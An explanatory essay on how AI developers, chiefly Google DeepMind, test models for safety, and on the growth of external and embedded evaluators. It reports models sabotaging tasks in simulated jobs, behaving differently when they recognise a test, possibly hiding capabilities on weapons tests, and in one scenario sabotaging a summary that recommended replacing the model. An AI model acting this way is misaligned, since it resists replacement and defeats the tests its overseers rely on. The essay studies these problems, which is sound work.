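Larger samples don't correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in tasks it classifies as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests, and it correctly classifies 60% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2%, or 1.1%, which is little more than half the 2% rate in real use. Running 30,000 trials instead of 1,000 would make the 1.1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 2%.

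Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used an automated auditor to put Gemini models into simulated jobs where they could sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried harder to provoke them. Models that recognised a test usually behaved more safely, but sometimes a model misbehaved because it concluded that the test was measuring its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. So testers can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use.

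Small changes in wording also had large effects. In one scenario, a model asked to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it sabotaged the task 6.2% of the time. The rate fell to 0.2% after the researchers removed a sentence about wiping its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The original test may have partly measured how readily the model plays a role in a dramatic story. Such role-play is still a safety problem if real users write dramatic prompts, but it is a different problem from a model having a lasting aim of its own.

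The researchers' main remedy was to make the tests more like real work. They gave Gemini coding tasks in the company's own research software, where a model with harmful aims would have a natural opportunity to weaken a safeguard. In one task, the model reviewed a series of code changes that included an upgrade to the system that monitors models for scheming. The researchers concluded that current Gemini models don't appear to have consistent harmful aims, although some prompts can lead them to scheme in sophisticated ways. These realistic tests cover fewer situations than the simulated ones, and the researchers did not check whether the models could tell a test from real work when shown one of each.

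A model might recognise that it is being tested for weapons risks and hide what it can do, so a finding that its capabilities are below a critical level could be wrong. The Argon report's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

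## What outside researchers, testers and critics add

Google wrote most of the accounts of its own testing and chose what to include. Weidinger and colleagues hope that external evaluators (people or organisations outside the developer that test its model) will confirm the developer's results, judge whether its safeguards work and find harms that its own tests miss.

They also want shared standards for testing, but argue that companies, governments and civil society first need to agree more closely on which risks matter. Standing scientific panels could help by updating threat models (descriptions of who might do harm with a model, and how), risk thresholds and advice on testing. One of their examples, a British government report on the state of AI science, has since become an international series. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) come from universities, think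 tanks and testing organisations, including Apollo Research.

### Scrutiny without leaks

Outsiders can examine a test most thoroughly when its prompts are public, but published prompts can end up in training data (data contamination), and developers may optimize for the score rather than for what the test is meant to measure (Goodhart's law). Publishing the method but not the prompts solves only part of this problem. For example, a developer might say its hate speech test covers 12 languages, and only someone who read the Japanese prompts would discover that they were translated English insults.

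Weidinger and colleagues suggest structured access as a remedy, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled system without ever receiving a copy of it. They add that similar infrastructure could protect the tests. For example, an evaluator could load secret prompts and the developer could load the model into a secure computing environment that releases only the scores, so neither would have access to what the other had loaded.

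William Isaac, a senior author of the report, later worked on a trial of this idea at Google DeepMind. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents cryptographically secure environments as a way to build trust in proprietary benchmarks.

Secure environments prevent leaks but don't fix a bad test, so someone independent of the developer still has to read and judge the prompts.

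### The call for an evaluation science

In a March 2025 paper with eight people from outside Google, Weidinger and Isaac expanded the report's call for better science. Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, was a co-lead author, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In that paper, Weidinger and colleagues describe what would make evaluation a science. Researchers would need theories about the systems they test, stated as hypotheses that a test could contradict. A theory might predict, for instance, that a model trained to please people will accept more false claims as a conversation gets longer. A team could check that and revise the theory if the prediction failed. A score of 83% on a bias benchmark makes no such prediction. Researchers would also need instruments that give consistent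 results that hold outside the laboratory, and they would have to keep refining them.

The paper draws three lessons from older industries. One is to measure what happens in real use, both before and after release. Aircraft designers run simulations before anyone flies, and drug companies test in stages before they expose vulnerable patients. But trials still miss some problems. Reports to an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, and health authorities then adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. An equivalent database for AI would collect incidents from many companies, which developers could use to improve their pre-release tests.

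Another lesson is to keep revising what a test measures. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driving lessons, licences and drink-driving laws. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to whether cars protected the people inside them, and European rules later covered the protection of pedestrians and cyclists too. For AI, the authors imagine monitoring that shows a model writes working code that users often misunderstand. Developers could then add a test of its readability.

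The last lesson is to build institutions. The authors cite an official estimate that vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. They also report the campaigner Ralph Nader's view that enforcement explains much of the success. The regulator could make manufacturers recall defective cars, which a crash test can't do. The analogy therefore supports testing backed by legal powers much better than it supports testing alone.

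The paper gets the history of American food and drug regulation out of order. It places Harvey Wiley's "Poison Squad", volunteers who ate suspect food additives, at an agency created by a 1938 law, but Wiley began those experiments at the Department of Agriculture in 1902 and died in 1930. His results helped win support for the first national food and drug law, in 1906. The correct order changes the lesson. A small government laboratory produced useful evidence before a strong regulator existed, so AI evaluators may not have to wait for one either.

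The authors acknowledge that the comparison with cars and medicines has limits. A drug trial can focus on one illness and one dose, whereas developers design general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed. The same prompt can also produce different replies, and people may form attachments to a chatbot over months. The authors suggest starting with the riskiest settings, such as medicine and law, or with the most vulnerable users.

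Cost is another obstacle. Researchers at Stanford built HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and ran it on 30 models in 2022. One run cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft waived their charges. The open models took 20,000 hours on A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, or more than two years on a single chip. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. Google could easily pay the HELM bill, but many university groups would struggle to pay it each time a company releases a new model.

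### Two views of red teaming

In the 2024 report, Weidinger and colleagues present red teaming as a way around benchmarks' gaps in coverage and data contamination. In the 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues write that red teaming and case-by-case audits "fall woefully short" of allowing systematic assessment and accountability.

Both views can be right because they concern different uses. Red teaming is good for finding failures but poor for comparing models. If one team finds twelve failures in model A and another finds five in model B, B may be safer, or its testers may have had less time or skill. A developer can use either list to fix its model, but a regulator couldn't use them to rank the two models. The 2024 report already hints at this limit when it calls for the field to go beyond benchmarks and red teaming, and the later paper states it much more directly.

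The 2025 paper adds agreement from people at several companies and universities, and evidence from other industries. But like the report, it contains no experiment comparing the methods.

### What outside testers found in Gemini

Google's use of external evaluators gives a more direct check on the report's claims. *Gemini* reports that a small set of outside groups had several weeks with a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra. They looked at autonomous replication (whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help), weapons, hacking and harms to society. They had black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read replies but couldn't inspect the model's weights. They also couldn't use the model as it was before safety training.

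Google wanted most of this testing done with the safety filters on, to match what a user would encounter. That is a reasonable way to estimate harm from ordinary use, but a poor way to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, because the thief could remove the filters and train the model further.

Weidinger and colleagues say these outside tests produced insights that would have been hard to get otherwise, but they don't give an example. Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives one in which outside researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for democratic harms and radicalisation. They measured how well it recognised harmful inputs and how far it complied with harmful requests. Google had no internal evaluation that matched these harms. It passed the findings to the relevant teams for monitoring and, where necessary, mitigation.

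This modestly supports the claim that outsiders find gaps. The document includes no scores for these tests, so readers can't tell whether the gap hid a serious problem. It also doesn't mention whether Google later built its own test. It is unclear, too, who noticed the gap. Google selected groups for their expertise in areas such as societal risk and let them design their own methods. If Google asked for tests of radicalisation, it may already have known it lacked one.

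In other areas the outsiders mostly confirmed what Google had found. Both judged the model highly capable at hacking tasks. For chemical and biological weapons, outside experts played attackers with a mission, limited resources and a deadline, and used the model to write a plan. The plans were graded on both science and logistics. The model sometimes gave detailed and accurate information, but the steps were too general to enable an attack. This exercise is closer to a real threat than the hostile questions Google used for the first Gemini models, because an attacker needs a workable plan as well as correct answers.

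The programme had clear limits. The outside groups tested a preview version from May 2025 rather than the final model, while Google's own dangerous-capability tests covered versions up to June. No outside group had tested the cheaper Flash models at the time of writing. The groups wrote their reports independently, but Google paid them, and its experts decided how severe each finding was.

### Access in late 2026

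In 2026, evaluators began to ask for much more than a few weeks of access to a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside a company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, which nobody can judge from the model's replies. The article cites an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a problem that arose far earlier in development than outside tests usually begin.

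Weidinger and colleagues had used similar reasoning to spread Google's own tests across a model's life cycle. Apollo extends this reasoning to outsiders and proposes embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

Google has allowed some access to unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, assessed the AI agents used inside Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This was much more access than Google allowed in the black-box tests of Gemini 2.5.

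Google also joined five other companies in a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies later agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. How much these audits add will depend on what the auditors can see and publish.

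Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its own risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members get company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

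Those redactions soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is a real improvement, but it falls short of what Google DeepMind hoped for in its 2024 report, which was for the wider scientific community to examine evaluation methods.

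OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a narrower task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the programme on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
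|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks on site |
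| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme doesn't meet that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

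The rule on conversations could matter more than the missing Slack access. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

The standards that Weidinger and colleagues called for in 2024 still don't exist for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years, so money is becoming less of an obstacle for evaluators backed by a large company.

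Independence may become harder to secure. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so anyone applying these conditions to it would want to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

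### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's technical report on *Gemini 2.5* cites the 2024 report, but this is not independent support because Google is citing its own work. The 2025 paper on evaluation science comes closer to a critical response, although two of its ten authors also co-wrote the 2024 report. The most prominent public argument about Google's safety testing in this period was about what the company disclosed.

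Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as an experimental model, without a model card. The company said it had run development and assurance evaluations before the release, but outsiders had no results to examine. Google published a card about three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency.

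In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking international promises on AI safety. The promises, which Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, included being open about testing. Google denied breaking them. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. Google had labelled the model experimental, but the public could already use it and could be harmed by it.

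The outside tests in the later technical report can't show whether the March release was safe, because the testers used the May preview. The dispute is good evidence that Google's disclosure lagged behind its releases. It doesn't show how good the testing methods were, since a company can run good or poor tests regardless of when, or whether, it publishes them.
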